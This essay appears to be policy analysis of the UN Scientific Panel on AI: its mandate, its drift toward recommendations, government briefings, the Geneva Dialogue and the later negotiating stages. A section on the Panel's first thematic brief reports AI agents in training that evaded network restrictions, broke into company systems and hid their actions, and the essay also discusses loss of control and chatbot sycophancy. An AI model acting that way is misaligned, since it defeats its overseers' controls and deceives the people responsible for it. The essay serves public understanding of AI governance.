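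The last passage is the clearest breach. The Panel called for regulating "the persuasion and manipulation of machinery itself", as well as what AI systems produce. It may be right, but in its own list of evidence gaps it describes the evidence on how well governance instruments work as "thin". If that evidence is thin, the Panel cannot know that this change is the most urgent.

#### A defence of the stronger wording

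Some of these sentences rest on aims that governments have already endorsed, such as protecting children. A panel that described serious dangers in a neutral tone might also mislead readers about their severity. The European Union had this difficulty in mind when it asked how the Panel would convey a need for action.

Conditional advice usually solves the problem. The Panel could have written that if governments want to limit manipulation by AI, rules on individual messages will miss the design choices that determine who sees them, and then cited the studies and said how strong they were. A government could still reply that it considers such rules a threat to free speech. The surgeon in the earlier example likewise gives the odds and leaves the decision to the patient.

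Most of the report meets the standard. The sentences that fail it are mainly about governance, and several are in the opening summaries and closing paragraphs of chapters, where readers are most likely to find and quote them. For example, the Panel ended its discussion of AI agents by writing that they "demand" action. If governments had to approve the report line by line, they would probably have removed such sentences, and perhaps some well-supported ones too. Because they don't, the Panel's members have to keep prescriptive language out themselves.

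UN publicity then went further when UN India's *AI explained* introduced the findings under the subtitle "Why the world needs to act now".

#### Support for the UN's own plans

Two passages are awkward because they favor the UN's own initiatives. In one, the Panel wrote that a Global Fund on AI, which Guterres had proposed, "may help" countries pay for data, computing power and talent. In the other, it called for more sustained discussion between AI companies, governments and scientists, and described a UN platform as "one promising option" for hosting it. The Dialogue, which is such a platform, opened five days later.

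The wording is cautious, and the Panel presented the UN platform as an addition to other forums, but it cited no study to support either idea. The Secretary-General chose the Panel's members, and the office that coordinates its secretariat also helps run the Dialogue. There is no sign that anyone asked the Panel for these sentences. Still, the United States had already told the Assembly that AI governance was not the UN's business, and it could now quote them as evidence that a supposedly neutral panel had taken the other side.

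### Governance, scope and next steps

The General Assembly did not include governance among the Panel's subjects, but the Panel titled its seventh chapter "Management, governance and reliability". In that chapter, the Panel counts more than 40 types of governance instrument and judges them fragmented and insufficient.

The Panel can reasonably report whether a rule has worked, because some of the rule's effects are on AI and the people who use it. Calling a set of rules "insufficient" is harder to defend, because that depends on how much risk a government is willing to accept, which no study can settle.

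Under "Scope of mandate", the only exclusion the Panel mentions is military AI. It therefore left out the malicious use of chemical and biological technologies where this concerns the military. It did cover non-state groups and individuals, and reported that AI is lowering the expertise they need to develop dangerous biological agents, though the full extent of the risk remains poorly understood. The Panel has thus begun to draw the line according to who would use the technology. This is workable for biology, where the same laboratory method may serve a terrorist or an army, but it leaves members without guidance when they cannot separate military from non-state use.

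The section on next steps lists possible thematic briefs on subjects from child safety to financial markets. One would cover governance instruments and how to evaluate them, which would take the Panel further into the subject that negotiators withheld from it.

The second promise may affect the Panel's independence more. The Panel says it will take the Dialogue's outcomes into account and "stands ready to take on new tasks as set by Member States". Negotiators had removed the formal route for sending suggestions from the Dialogue to the Panel, and the Panel has restored an informal one. That should make its work more relevant. But "tasks as set" suggests that governments can assign the Panel work, and the resolution gives them no power to do so. "Will consider requests" would have been safer, because the Panel will now find it harder to refuse if a large group of countries asks for a brief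 on a rival's AI exports.

### Disagreement, priorities and company evidence

In July 2026, Tucker and colleagues criticized how the Panel turned research into conclusions. The published text at least partly addresses some of their criticisms.

Critics objected that the Panel had smoothed over disagreement, even though it describes documenting disagreement as part of its mandate. This is too harsh on the economic chapter, which sets out forecasts of AI's effect on productivity ranging from less than 1 per cent over ten years to a tenfold rise in output under full automation, a scenario in which real wages fall sharply. The chapter also contrasts American research, which found that relative employment fell by about 15 per cent among workers aged 22 to 25 in occupations exposed to AI, with Danish data that show almost no effect on jobs, hours or pay.

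The criticism is fairer for the passage on losing control of AI agents. The Panel wrote that this risk "grows significantly" as the agents gain autonomy and that current oversight cannot manage it adequately. It cited no source there and mentioned no expert who disagrees. The report also lacks standard phrases for degrees of confidence, which the IPCC uses, so readers cannot easily tell a well-established finding from a plausible one.

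A second objection was that the Panel gave no reason for emphasising the most advanced AI and catastrophic risks over the everyday harms of existing systems. Tucker and colleagues noticed that this emphasis matches the research interests of some prominent members, though they did not question those members' integrity.

The complaint is overstated if judged by the space each topic gets. Four of the seven domain chapters deal mainly with uses and harms that already exist, including deepfakes, poor performance in most languages and the effects of chatbots on children. The emphasis is more apparent in the publicity, such as the Panel's website, which gives the report's "central warning" as the failure of safeguards to keep up with AI's capabilities. Bengio told the Assembly that members had chosen the themes they considered most pressing and relevant to policy, but he did not say how the Panel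 applied that criterion or what it left out.

The third objection was that the Panel relied on company results and on research close to the industry after warning that AI companies design most of the tests of their own systems. A box on cybersecurity, for example, draws on Anthropic's account of what its Mythos model could do.

The Panel had little choice but to use company results, because it may not do research of its own and outsiders often cannot examine the most advanced systems before their release. Without those results, it could have said almost nothing about some of the most important capabilities. The Panel sometimes warns the reader, as when it notes that AI developers "reportedly" use AI to write 75 per cent of their new code. It could do this consistently by stating, for each main finding, who produced the evidence and whether anyone independent had repeated the test.

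Amandeep Gill, whose office coordinates the secretariat, made the problem worse in a UN press release by describing the report's account of unequal benefits from AI as "independently verified". Gathering existing studies does not verify their findings. If several of them rely on the same company's figures, an error in those figures will be repeated in each study and then in the report.

Tucker and colleagues also thought the Panel should have drawn more on experience with laws already in force, such as the European Union's AI Act and China's binding rules on algorithms. The Panel used some of this experience, including an analysis of more than 700 decisions by European data protection authorities. Using more would have produced useful evidence, but also more complaints that the Panel was grading governments' policies.

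### What the definition of AI leaves out

A definition of AI seems an unlikely subject for a political dispute. But Salvaggio (2026), in *How the UN’s Scientific Panel Erases Human Responsibility for AI*, argued that the Panel had defined AI in a way that hides the people who make it. The article compares the Panel's definition with earlier ones from the European Union and the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries:

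| Definition | Where people appear |
|---|---|
| OECD, 2019 | Humans define the system's objectives and design how it operates |
| OECD, 2023 | No mention of human-defined objectives or of design |
| EU AI Act, 2024 | Design returns, but human-defined objectives do not |
| The Panel, 2026 | No mention of design or objectives; systems "perceive, learn and act" |

The Panel wrote that chatbots "have developed sycophancy", meaning a tendency to flatter users and agree with them. Salvaggio argued that wording like this spreads into policy, especially in countries that depend on the Panel for their evidence. In Salvaggio's account, companies strengthened the tendency by training chatbots on people's ratings of their answers, then released the products because they profit from users' attention. The Panel's wording makes flattery look like a trait of the machine and leaves out these decisions, which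 a regulator could ask a company to change.

The criticism of the wording is sound, but the claim that responsible people are "effectively absent" from the report goes too far. The Panel wrote that private firms make many of the decisions about training data, safeguards and release. It described AI persuasion as "engineered, not inevitable", and reported that developers' choices in the later stages of training can make a model up to 51 per cent more persuasive. Salvaggio quoted the Panel's statement that design and deployment decisions are the main drivers of harm. Salvaggio has a better case about the workers who label data for AI systems, whom the Panel barely mentioned except as part of a supply chain that needs more study.

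The Panel could also defend leaving human-defined objectives out of its definition. One of the main scientific disputes about AI is whether training can produce systems that pursue aims their developers never intended. A definition that assumes humans set all the objectives would settle that dispute in advance, but one in which systems "act" leans toward the view that training can produce such systems. The Panel could have avoided favoring either side by stating that people design, train and deploy AI systems, and that the systems may still behave in ways nobody intended.

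#### Example: two reports on road deaths

Suppose a city asks two researchers to report on road deaths, and every sentence they write is true. One writes about speeding, drunk driving and drivers looking at their phones. The other writes about missing crossings, poor lighting and wide roads that encourage speed.

The council will probably spend money on policing and driver training after reading the first report, and rebuild some junctions after reading the second. Neither researcher recommended anything, but each choice of subject made one response seem natural and another irrelevant.

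The Panel has to choose what to cover in every chapter, and those choices have political effects. A report that gives ten pages to losing control of AI and one to data centres' water use will direct attention and money towards the first. To judge what is "policy-relevant", the Panel also has to guess which policies governments might adopt. No procedure can remove this element of politics, because no report can cover everything.

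The Panel could, however, open its choices to challenge by publishing a list of the subjects it considered, with a sentence on why it chose some and postponed others. A government that disliked the result would then have to dispute those reasons rather than simply claim that the members had followed their own interests.

### The first thematic brief

Between May and July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was training and testing got around restrictions on their network access and broke into parts of OpenAI's and Hugging Face's systems, without a human directing the individual steps. The Panel published its brief on the incident on 21 September. The brief drew on disclosures from both companies, wider research and an independent investigation by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems. The Panel therefore did not rely only on OpenAI's own account, which answers part of the July criticism.

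The brief also seems closer to the non-prescriptive standard than the Preliminary Report. According to the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, the brief reviews methods from aviation, nuclear power and cybersecurity as options for decision-makers and makes no recommendations. The choice of examples still matters, because governments regulate aviation and nuclear power very strictly, and comparing AI to them makes strict regulation of AI seem normal. A comparison with ordinary office software would have suggested lighter regulation.

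#### What happened and what might happen

In its press release *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together* (2026), the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI separated its account of the incident from its discussion of the future. It defined loss of control as a situation where humans cannot reliably direct, constrain or stop an autonomous AI system. The Panel did not predict a severe case or estimate how likely one is, and it added that this uncertainty is not evidence that humans will stay in control.

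Separating the facts from the forecast is a good way to write for governments that disagree. A government can accept that the agents broke into the systems and still doubt that more capable agents will escape control. If the Panel had combined the two, a government that rejected the forecast would have had a reason to reject the facts as well.

The press release is less careful. Bengio said that three conditions researchers had long considered dangerous in combination had come together in a real system: the system had a goal that people did not intend, it was able to act on that goal, and nothing around it prevented this. But people stopped the agents. The incident therefore shows that the three conditions can occur together outside a laboratory, but not how often they would end in loss of control. The Panel also wrote that the traditional model of safeguarding "is unravelling", a broad claim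 about the present state of AI safety.

That phrase made the headline of Xinhua's *Traditional safeguards for AI agents are unraveling* (2026). The UN's own news service presented the brief as a demand, in a story that also appeared as Global Issues' *UN panel calls for stronger safeguards as AI agents advance* (2026). The Panel was partly to blame. It kept recommendations out of the brief but put one in the press release, the text that reporters were most likely to read. There, Panel member Qinghua Lu said that "we need to adapt existing safeguards and develop new ones".

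#### The model's behaviour or the company's

In October 2026, Tucker, Dignum and Ericson argued in *The UN's AI Panel Sees Misalignment. We See Corporate (Mis)Behavior* that the Panel had chosen the wrong explanation. In their view, the agents did what OpenAI had built them to do. If a company gives an agent a fixed goal, removes the legitimate ways to reach it and enforces its rules weakly, a harmful shortcut is the logical result. They saw a familiar failure of secure design and oversight, and thought the Panel should have made corporate liability central.

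The Panel did address the company's role, naming neglected cybersecurity as the immediate lesson. It also included a note on language that partly answers Salvaggio's complaint. There, the Panel explains that words such as "goal" and "cheat" describe observable behaviour and do not imply a humanlike mind, and it attributes that behaviour to "deliberate corporate choices" about training, testing and deployment.

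Tucker and colleagues showed that the Panel did not follow this note throughout the brief. The Panel wrote that agents had "willingly" risked getting no reward in order to help the group, and compared their written reasoning with a pattern from human psychology. A reader who has forgotten the note will think the agents have minds and are conspiring.

But their alternative also goes beyond the evidence. They treated an agent's written reasoning as plausible text that reveals no intention. Researchers disagree about how far such text reflects what drives a system's behaviour, and in its July report the Panel called the method promising, as long as the reasoning proves faithful. Both explanations could also be true. A company can be careless and its training can also produce agents that hide what they do, so fixing the carelessness would not necessarily stop the hiding.

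The Panel wrote that civil liability can make companies bear some of the costs of unsafe activity. It then listed the difficulties with AI: proving causation, deciding what counts as reasonable care, and dealing with losses too large for one firm to cover. Tucker and colleagues wanted more than this, but declaring liability to be the answer would have meant recommending a policy. The Panel was right to describe the option along with its problems, provided it was equally frank about technical remedies. To some extent it was, since it acknowledged that neither technical controls nor attempts to give AI the right goals are known to work perfectly.

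The brief also reports disagreement somewhat better. The Panel wrote that some experts find human extinction or marginalisation plausible while others consider it highly unlikely, and that no reliable estimate exists. Tucker and colleagues regarded this as false neutrality that still serves to justify concern. The Panel's wording is at least more informative than the July passage on loss of control, which mentioned no dissent. Governments would be helped more by an account of why the experts disagree, because they could then look for evidence that might settle the question.

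#### The remark about collective security

The Panel found that a local failure of AI agents could spread across companies and countries, and that no single organisation or country sees enough incidents to spot every pattern. It then suggested that AI safety may be becoming "a matter of collective security" as well as a question of how companies are run.

In ordinary English, this means that countries depend on one another for their safety. At the UN, "collective security" refers more specifically to the system in which states respond together to threats to peace, with the Security Council at its centre. The Council met on AI and international security two days after the brief came out, and Bengio attended.

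The remark is cautious, but it goes beyond how a failure spreads to who should deal with it. A government could accept the facts behind it without wanting the Security Council involved. The remark also brings the Panel close to the military subjects that the resolution excludes. Diplomats who want AI on the Council's agenda can now cite scientists in support, and their opponents have a reason to accuse the Panel of exceeding its mandate. The Panel would have lost little by stopping at the finding that failures can cross borders.

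#### What speed costs

The Panel released the brief as an "advance unedited version", the UN's label for a document it has not finished editing. Xinhua reported that the Panel did this so world leaders would have the brief during the General Assembly's High-level Week, when many presidents and prime ministers are in New York.

The timing made the brief more relevant, because governments deciding what to do about AI agents in 2026 would have had little use for a perfect account of the incident if it arrived in 2028. But the Panel chose to publish when its words would have the most political effect, before it had finished checking them. The press release prints Lu's sentence about the need for new safeguards twice, which is a sign of haste.

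Panel members may have reviewed the science closely even though the brief is "unedited". The press release mentions no outside review, and there was little time for one. METR's report dates from August, so the Panel had between three and seven weeks to study it, write the brief and agree on the text. Independent specialists would have been especially useful for checking OpenAI's and Hugging Face's accounts of the incident, because the two companies knew far more about it than any Panel member.

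The Panel could have had five independent specialists review the brief for two weeks, but that would have delayed it until early October, after the leaders had gone home. Alternatively, the Panel could have split the brief in two. It could have sent a few pages on what had happened, and how sure it was, to New York in September, and sent the discussion of future risks later, after review.

The Panel has promised to post updated versions at the same address and list the earlier ones below. This is a real safeguard if the Panel keeps the old texts available and explains each change. Factual corrections would suggest that the process works. If a later version softened a sentence about OpenAI or dropped a reference to collective security, the Panel would need to explain why, because a company or a government might have complained.

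The Panel will have less reason to rush its first full annual report. Ten months separate the release of the Preliminary Report from the second Dialogue in May 2027. That would leave about six months for writing even if review took sixteen weeks, as the IPCC's two main rounds normally do.

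## Presenting the findings to governments

The Panel presents its annual report to governments at the Dialogue, which companies, researchers and civil society groups also attend. Its Co-Chairs can also brief the General Assembly up to twice a year. The 2025 resolution describes the purpose of these briefings as "to hear views", so governments can comment on the Panel's work there but cannot give it instructions.

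### The Assembly briefing of 19 June 2026

The first briefing took place on 19 June 2026, twelve days before the Panel published its Preliminary Report. The resolution allows up to two briefings a year and sets no minimum. According to UN Transcripts, four groups of countries, 30 individual states and the Holy See spoke. Groups had five minutes each and individual states had three. The United States, which had voted against the list of members in February, did not speak.

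Governments disagreed about whether the Panel should give advice:

- The Group of 77 and China asked whether the report would include "concrete and actionable recommendations".
- China, speaking for itself, wanted practical recommendations and examples of best practice.
- The Philippines asked for recommendations written for developing countries.
- Russia expected a politically neutral text, but also asked what steps the Panel thought necessary to keep AI under human oversight.
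- Switzerland said that drafting political recommendations was not the Panel's role.
- France urged the Panel to stay completely independent and not to be afraid of raising the alarm.
- The United Kingdom, like the European Union, asked how the Panel would convey a clear need for action within its mandate.

In its statement, India aligned itself with the Group of 77, which wanted recommendations, but also asked the Panel to stay "firmly anchored" in its mandate and warned it against policy prescription (Parvathaneni, 2026, *Interactive dialogue by the co-chairs of the Independent International Scientific Panel*).

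Bengio replied that the Panel makes no recommendations, because they would quickly politicise its work. Ressa agreed that policy was the governments' job, but added, "So we recommend, but you must create and implement policies". This was probably a slip, but a government that wanted recommendations could have come away expecting some.

The briefing also partly made up for the lack of a link from the Dialogue back to the Panel. The ambassadors of El Salvador and Estonia were the Dialogue's Co-Chairs. At the briefing, El Salvador said it was looking for ways to bring Panel members into the Dialogue's thematic discussions, and Estonia asked how the Panel would work with governments afterwards.

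### Hearing views before and after a draft

The effect of a government's comment depends on when the Panel hears it. The United Arab Emirates, for example, asked in June whether the report covered people with disabilities. If a government raises this while members are still choosing their subjects, they can look for studies on it without being steered towards a particular finding. After publication, the Panel can only add the subject to next year's list.

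The risk of political influence arises while the panel's members are weighing the evidence. A country with many data centres could ask them to reconsider a paragraph on water use, and tired members might soften it to avoid a quarrel.

This period was over by 19 June. Bengio told the Assembly that every panel member had been able to read the whole text and approve or reject it. Members could record disagreement at the end of the report, but none did. Governments were therefore commenting on a text they had not read and could no longer change. This protected the findings but limited what governments could usefully say. South Korea asked to see the report before the Dialogue, and Pakistan wanted early information about its scope.

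The same comments came well before the Panel's next report, which it is due to present in May 2027. Indonesia asked for more case studies from developing countries, and members have time to add them or decide against it.

The resolution does not fix dates for the briefings. If the Assembly held one in March 2027, governments would be speaking to authors who were still settling their conclusions, though at least in public, where rival governments could hear them. Written questions are harder for outsiders to track. The European Union promised to send a longer list of questions in writing, and the presiding officer invited others to do the same. The Panel could publish these questions with its answers, and hold its main briefing soon after each Dialogue, when a new report is still an outline.

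### The launch and the five days before Geneva

Guterres opened the launch of the report on 1 July, according to the United Nations' *Hybrid briefing by the UN Secretary-General to introduce the preliminary report*. His "single lesson" from the report was that the longer AI develops without common rules, the less influence governments and citizens will have over what happens. He told governments "do not wait" and then, out of respect for the Panel's independence, left its Co-Chairs to present the findings.

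His departure separated the speakers but not the messages. Reporters heard what governments should do before they heard what the Panel had found.

Reporters spent much of the briefing asking the Panel Co-Chairs for recommendations. One from Al Jazeera asked why the Panel had not said whether an international body should examine AI models before their release. Ressa answered that the report was usable "in Washington and Beijing and Manila" because it did not prescribe policy.

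A reporter from the news agency AFP pressed Bengio further, saying that the IPCC had spent its early years explaining the science, that this had not worked, and that many of its experts had since started telling governments what to do. Bengio replied that the UN had given the political task to the Dialogue, and that people who had seen governments argue over the IPCC's summaries had advised a clean separation.

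Ressa's next answer showed how hard this is to keep up. She said the report's "strongest directional claim" was its call to regulate the machinery of manipulation, one of the few passages in which the Panel clearly recommends a policy.

The Dialogue opened on Monday 6 July, five days after the launch, which left two full working days in most countries. A delegation had time to read the summary, check whether the Panel had criticised its country, and add a paragraph to a minister's speech. It had little time for its own scientists to check a finding against the cited studies, or to agree a detailed response with other governments. The organisers put copies on the delegates' chairs, which suggests they did not expect everyone to have read the report.

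It takes longer to challenge a finding than to welcome it, because a challenge needs evidence. The short interval therefore favoured praise.

### The first Dialogue

The Dialogue took place at the Palexpo conference centre in Geneva on 6 and 7 July 2026. CADE's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Co-Chairs’ Summary finally published* (2026) reports more than 3,000 participants, with delegations from 163 countries, over 60 ministers and more than 1,000 organisations. EEAS's *The EU at the AI for Good 2026 Summit* (2026) reports an attendance of over 4,200 people from more than 170 countries. Some of the difference may come from counting people who registered but did not attend.

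The programme, in Geneva time, was as follows:

| Time | Session |
|---|---|
| 6 July, 8:30–9:30 | Opening ceremony |
| 9:30–10:30 | Presentation of the Panel's report |
| 10:30–12:30 | Statements by governments |
| 12:30–13:30 | Mixed session of governments, companies, civil society and researchers |
| 15:00–17:00 | Two parallel discussions: AI's opportunities and implications; gaps between countries |
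| 7 July, 9:00–12:00 | Two parallel discussions: safe, secure and trustworthy AI; human rights |
| 13:30–15:00 | Existing initiatives on AI governance |
| 15:00–16:30 | Statements by governments, continued |
| 16:30–18:00 | Mixed closing session |

The Panel had one hour of the Dialogue's roughly fourteen and a half to present its findings. The United Nations had planned for governments and other participants to respond briefly during that hour, but only Panel members spoke, according to the UN transcript, *Setting the Scene*. Bengio and Ressa gave speeches, and one member from each of the seven working groups summarised its findings. The Dialogue Co-Chairs then moved on to government statements. Nobody asked the Panel a question, although it had told the press that more than 30 of its members would be in Geneva.

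#### What the Panel members said

Some of the presentations assessed the evidence well. Loreto Bravo, a member from Chile, told delegates that the report does not conclude that AI will cause mass unemployment. She presented the conflicting American and Danish evidence side by side and said that most of the research covers rich countries and large firms.

After describing several benefits of AI, Ressa told delegates about three individual cases that illustrated its risks. One was a machine translation into Tigrinya, a language of Eritrea and northern Ethiopia, that had turned intravenous antibiotics into "intravenous insecticides". The others were an AI model that found a 27-year-old flaw in a secure operating system, and a teenager who died after months of conversation with a chatbot. Cases like these help ministers understand a risk, but they cannot show how common it is.

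Other members went beyond the evidence. Balaraman Ravindran, from India, called for rapid, coordinated international standards. Song Haitao, from China, said through an interpreter that the international community "must build an equitable and measurable framework". Song also credited China with empowering developing countries through its cooperation with the UN. This praise was one sentence in a long session, but a delegate from a rival government would have noticed a Chinese expert praising China during the time set aside for the Panel.

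Ressa then pointed out each presenter's country to show how international the Panel is. In June, Brazil, Poland and the United Arab Emirates had likewise welcomed their own nationals on the Panel. National pride may give governments a reason to read the report, but it also encourages them to see members as national representatives, even though they have promised to serve in a personal capacity.

### How governments received the report

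Four of the first sixteen speakers in the government session mentioned the report, and none of the sixteen disputed it. Luxembourg's prime minister called it useful for political leaders. Lesotho welcomed the finding that AI's effects will depend on the choices governments make, and Algeria took note of the report "with appreciation".

The Group of 77 and China made the most use of the Panel's report. Uruguay, speaking for the bloc, said the report confirmed concerns that developing countries had raised throughout the process, especially about the concentration of computing power, data and expertise in a few places. It concluded that the next phase should focus on putting commitments into practice, with more money for training and infrastructure. Uruguay did not mention the Panel's warnings about losing control of AI in the part of the statement it read aloud.

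Most of the others described their national AI strategies. Saudi Arabia's minister said that two countries hold 90 per cent of the world's computing power. This matches the Panel's figures for the United States and China in the largest AI clusters, but he did not give a source.

Zambia came closest to contradicting the Panel. Speaking for a group of countries that promotes cooperation on AI skills and infrastructure, it said the group starts from the premise that AI is "a safe, secure, and trustworthy technology". This is hard to reconcile with the Panel's report, which describes unreliable safeguards. But Zambia also acknowledged new risks and asked countries to share safety tests, so the group may have been describing a goal.

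Governments could take the parts of the Preliminary Report they liked, so they had little reason to attack it. Annalena Baerbock, then President of the General Assembly, cited it when she called for investment in countries' ability to shape and evaluate AI, according to the United Nations' *Opening of the Global Dialogue on AI Governance*. She also called the report "final", although it was preliminary.

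Some speakers raised military uses of AI, which the resolution excludes. Guterres reminded delegates that the Dialogue was about civilian AI and then called for a ban on autonomous weapons. Luxembourg's prime minister said that countries should be ready to make binding rules on military AI where voluntary principles fall short. The Panel had not assessed military uses, so neither speaker could draw on its report to support these proposals.

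Civil society groups were more concerned about their own influence than about the findings. Global Network Initiative's *Governing AI Together* (2026) describes a meeting of 180 people in Geneva the day after the Dialogue. Participants complained that it was unclear how their contributions shaped the results. In a session on "red lines" for AI, they urged policymakers to draw on the harms that human rights groups have already documented instead of waiting for scientific consensus. Their position challenges the idea that governance should begin with the Panel, since it implies that governments already have enough evidence to act on some harms.

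### Following one finding from the report to the summary

An AI agent is a system that carries out tasks with little supervision. UN News' *‘The science is here’* reports a warning from the Panel that there are no scientific guarantees that AI agents will follow instructions, and that evidence is accumulating of cases where they already violate them.

This is a factual claim, with no figure for how often agents disobey and no judgment about how much risk a government should accept. One government could use it to justify compulsory testing before release, while another could use it to justify funding more research and leaving companies alone.

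The table follows the finding through the next few weeks.

| Date | Speaker or text | What became of the finding | "Is" or "should" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 July | Guterres, at the launch | Governments must "not wait" | Should |
| 1 July | Bengio, at the launch | No known technical guarantees that AI will follow instructions, norms or laws | Is |
| 1 July | Bengio, in the press release | Science cannot guarantee that AI will not cause catastrophic harm | Is, but a much broader claim |
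| 6 July | Guterres, in Geneva | Institutions are "not ready for machines that decide", and countries need common safety baselines | Is, then should |
| 6 July | Bengio, in Geneva | No known guarantees; governments and the public "need to wake up" | Is, then should |
| 6 July | Ressa, in Geneva | "Please act" | Should |
| Weeks later | Co-Chairs' summary | Not among the four main points of agreement | Neither |

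At the launch, Guterres became the first to turn the published report into an instruction to governments. He based it on the whole report, not just on its finding about AI agents. The Panel had already leaned towards a recommendation by writing that AI agents "demand" action. On 19 June, before governments could read the report, Ressa had also asked the Assembly to act.

As a political official, Guterres is entitled to interpret the science and set priorities. The difficulty is that in Geneva he did so before Bengio spoke for the Panel, telling delegates that the science carried "three warnings" and setting out four priorities for dealing with AI. If the Panel had spoken first, delegates could have compared his priorities with its findings.

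Bengio moved from the report's findings to his own opinion a second time, and more directly. He told delegates that there are no known technical guarantees that AI will follow human instructions, and that this matters more as AI becomes more powerful. He then reminded them that the report makes no specific policy recommendations. Shortly afterwards, he said that "in my opinion" the present path is seriously dangerous, that governments and the public need to wake up, and that "we need to correct the current trajectory".

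None of the first sixteen government speakers repeated the finding. Eswatini's prime minister came closest, saying that AI systems must not determine their own growth "outside clear human authority", but he did not mention the Panel. The next morning's session on safe and trustworthy AI was a more natural place to discuss the finding.

The Dialogue Co-Chairs published their summary some weeks later. UN Innovation Network's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance* lists the four areas in which they saw governments and others moving closer together:

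- AI's promise for development, provided that countries weigh its opportunities against its risks and build their own capacity
- the gaps between countries in computing power, data and skills
- human rights, and the protection of children in particular
- the need for international cooperation, with the UN as a "distinctive convening platform".

The finding about agents fits under "risks" in the first of these, but so does almost every other worry about AI. No one had to remove the finding for it to be lost in such a broad term. The Dialogue Co-Chairs were looking for points of agreement, and one of them, Egriselda López of El Salvador, said the summary would also draw on written submissions and conversations throughout the preparations. Much of that material probably predates the report.

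A governmental summary can therefore weaken a finding without rewriting it. The Dialogue Co-Chairs could prevent this by listing the Panel's main findings in an annex and noting which ones participants discussed. Readers would then know whether governments had rejected a finding or never discussed it. A weakened finding can still reach the 2027 consultations, because governments are to use both the Panel's report and the summary there.

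### Whether the Panel Co-Chairs may urge action

Bengio and Ressa repeatedly told governments that the Panel does not recommend policies, while also urging them to act. They can defend doing both, because neither gave up the right to speak as a citizen by accepting an unpaid seat on the Panel. A scientist who believes a danger is serious but describes it as a minor technical matter misleads people.

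Their case is stronger because research on AI's effects can take years, while companies release new systems every few months. Ressa asked ministers in Geneva not to "wait for certainty that will not arrive in time to matter". She said she had spent more than a decade warning about social media until the damage was done.

Personal advocacy may help keep policy advice out of the report, because a Panel Co-Chair who can publish an article about what governments should do has less reason to put the same advice into a chapter.

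The objection is that listeners cannot tell whether the Panel's leaders are speaking for the Panel or for themselves. In Geneva, Bengio said "in my opinion" just before making several appeals to governments, and delegates had to guess how many of the appeals the phrase covered. The other 38 members had agreed to the report, but there is no sign that they had agreed to the appeals.

The UN's own publicity made the confusion worse:

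- In its press release, the United Nations (2026) printed Bengio's statement about catastrophic harm as a personal quotation. In its account of the Dialogue's opening, the UN credited the same words to the Panel and changed the meaning, from science being unable to rule out catastrophic harm to a warning that AI "could" cause it.
- UN News reported Ressa's view that the risks are already "too high" in the same sentence as what "the report stated".
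- The press release attributes to Guterres a statement that the cost of waiting is rising. UN News' *Global push for AI governance amid warnings of ‘catastrophic harm’* gives the same statement as Ressa's, in an article that mixes quotations from the Panel Co-Chairs and the Dialogue Co-Chairs.
- The press release directs readers to a "personal message" from the Panel Co-Chairs at the same web address as the report.

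If the UN's own staff cannot keep the Panel's findings separate from the appeals, a busy delegate is unlikely to tell them apart. A government that dislikes the findings can also quote the appeals as proof that the Panel is campaigning.

Ressa's request, "Please act", names no specific policy, but it does favour action over waiting, which is also a policy choice. A government could accept every finding in the report and still reject her request because it believes that early rules would do more damage than the risks they are meant to reduce.

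A rule about when the Panel Co-Chairs may give their opinions would work better than a disclaimer. When they present a report or answer governments' questions about it, they would speak only about the evidence. Elsewhere they could argue for any position, under their own names and other job titles, while saying that the Panel had not endorsed their views. The UN would move their personal messages off the report's page and keep their opinions out of the Panel's press releases.

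This would bring the Panel somewhat less attention, because reporters would rather cover an appeal than a list of findings. But other people can make the appeal, as Guterres did on both occasions, and any government that finds the evidence alarming can say so at the Dialogue.

Delegates' speeches in May 2027 will give some indication of whether the confusion has lasted. If delegates credit the Panel with demands that appear only in speeches by its Co-Chairs, Bengio and Ressa, they will be treating the Co-Chairs' opinions as scientific findings in the negotiations.

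## Turning findings into agreed text and deciding whether the Panel continues

The first Dialogue resulted in a summary that only its two Co-Chairs had to agree on. They published the 18-page document on 8 September 2026, nine weeks after the Geneva meeting, according to *The UN Has Built a Universal Forum for AI Governance* (2026) by the Center on International Cooperation, a research institute at New York University.

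In 2027 governments have to agree on a text themselves. The UN General Assembly tasked the Co-Chairs of the second Dialogue with holding consultations among governments to reach "common understandings on priority areas". These will feed into the high-level review of the Global Digital Compact, where the Assembly may also decide whether the Panel and the Dialogue continue. Governments will bargain over the wording because others can quote it back to them in later negotiations, even though common understandings do not bind states as a treaty would.

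Human rights are a good example of the difference. The Geneva summary lists them among its areas of convergence. But *Dialogue as Governance* (2026), a post on the international law blog EJIL: Talk!, compared the statements made in Geneva and found that those by Japan, Türkiye, and the Group of 77 and China did not mention human rights, dignity or freedom. The European Union, Australia and Uruguay wanted AI grounded in international human rights law. Omitting human rights does not amount to opposing them, and the Group of 77 accepted them as one of the Dialogue's themes in 2025. Still, the two Co-Chairs can report convergence on their own judgement, whereas any government can object to such a claim during the consultations.

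### The timetable

The resolution sets no date for the consultations. It tells governments to take account of the summaries of "the previous Dialogues", in the plural, which suggests that they will finish the text after the New York meeting on 3–4 May 2027. Oweke (2026), in *The World Is Trying to Govern AI. The UN Wants In*, also expected both summaries to feed into the consultations. But the Co-Chairs could start earlier. Before May, governments might have only the Preliminary Report and the thematic briefs to work from, because the Panel may not release its first full report until just before the Dialogue.

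The date of the Compact review is also uncertain. The resolution places it in the Assembly's 82nd session, which runs from September 2027 to September 2028. The Center on International Cooperation's *Connecting the IISP-AI to the Second Global Dialogue on AI* (2026) puts it in September 2027, while Oweke expected it between October 2027 and August 2028. If the second summary also takes nine weeks, it will come out in early July 2027. A September review would then leave governments about two months to turn both summaries into an agreed text, so they would probably reuse wording from earlier UN documents, which contain none of the Panel's findings.

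A finding can get into the process, or drop out of it, at six stages:

| Stage | Who controls the wording | How a finding gets in | How it weakens or drops out |
|---|---|---|---|
| The Panel's annual report, by May 2027 | The Panel | Members agree to print it | Members soften it or leave it out |
| Choice of topics for the Dialogue | Dialogue Co-Chairs | They choose a topic that it bears on | No session covers it |
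| Second Dialogue, 3–4 May | Each speaker | The Panel presents it and governments respond | Nobody responds |
| Co-Chairs' summary, perhaps July | Dialogue Co-Chairs | They report the finding and the reactions to it | They fold it into a broad term such as "risks" |
| Common understandings, no date set | Governments | The Co-Chairs or a government put it in a draft | A government objects, or trades it for something else |
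| Compact review, from September 2027 | General Assembly | The common understandings include it | Governments keep only general aims |

### The Panel's report is not a named input

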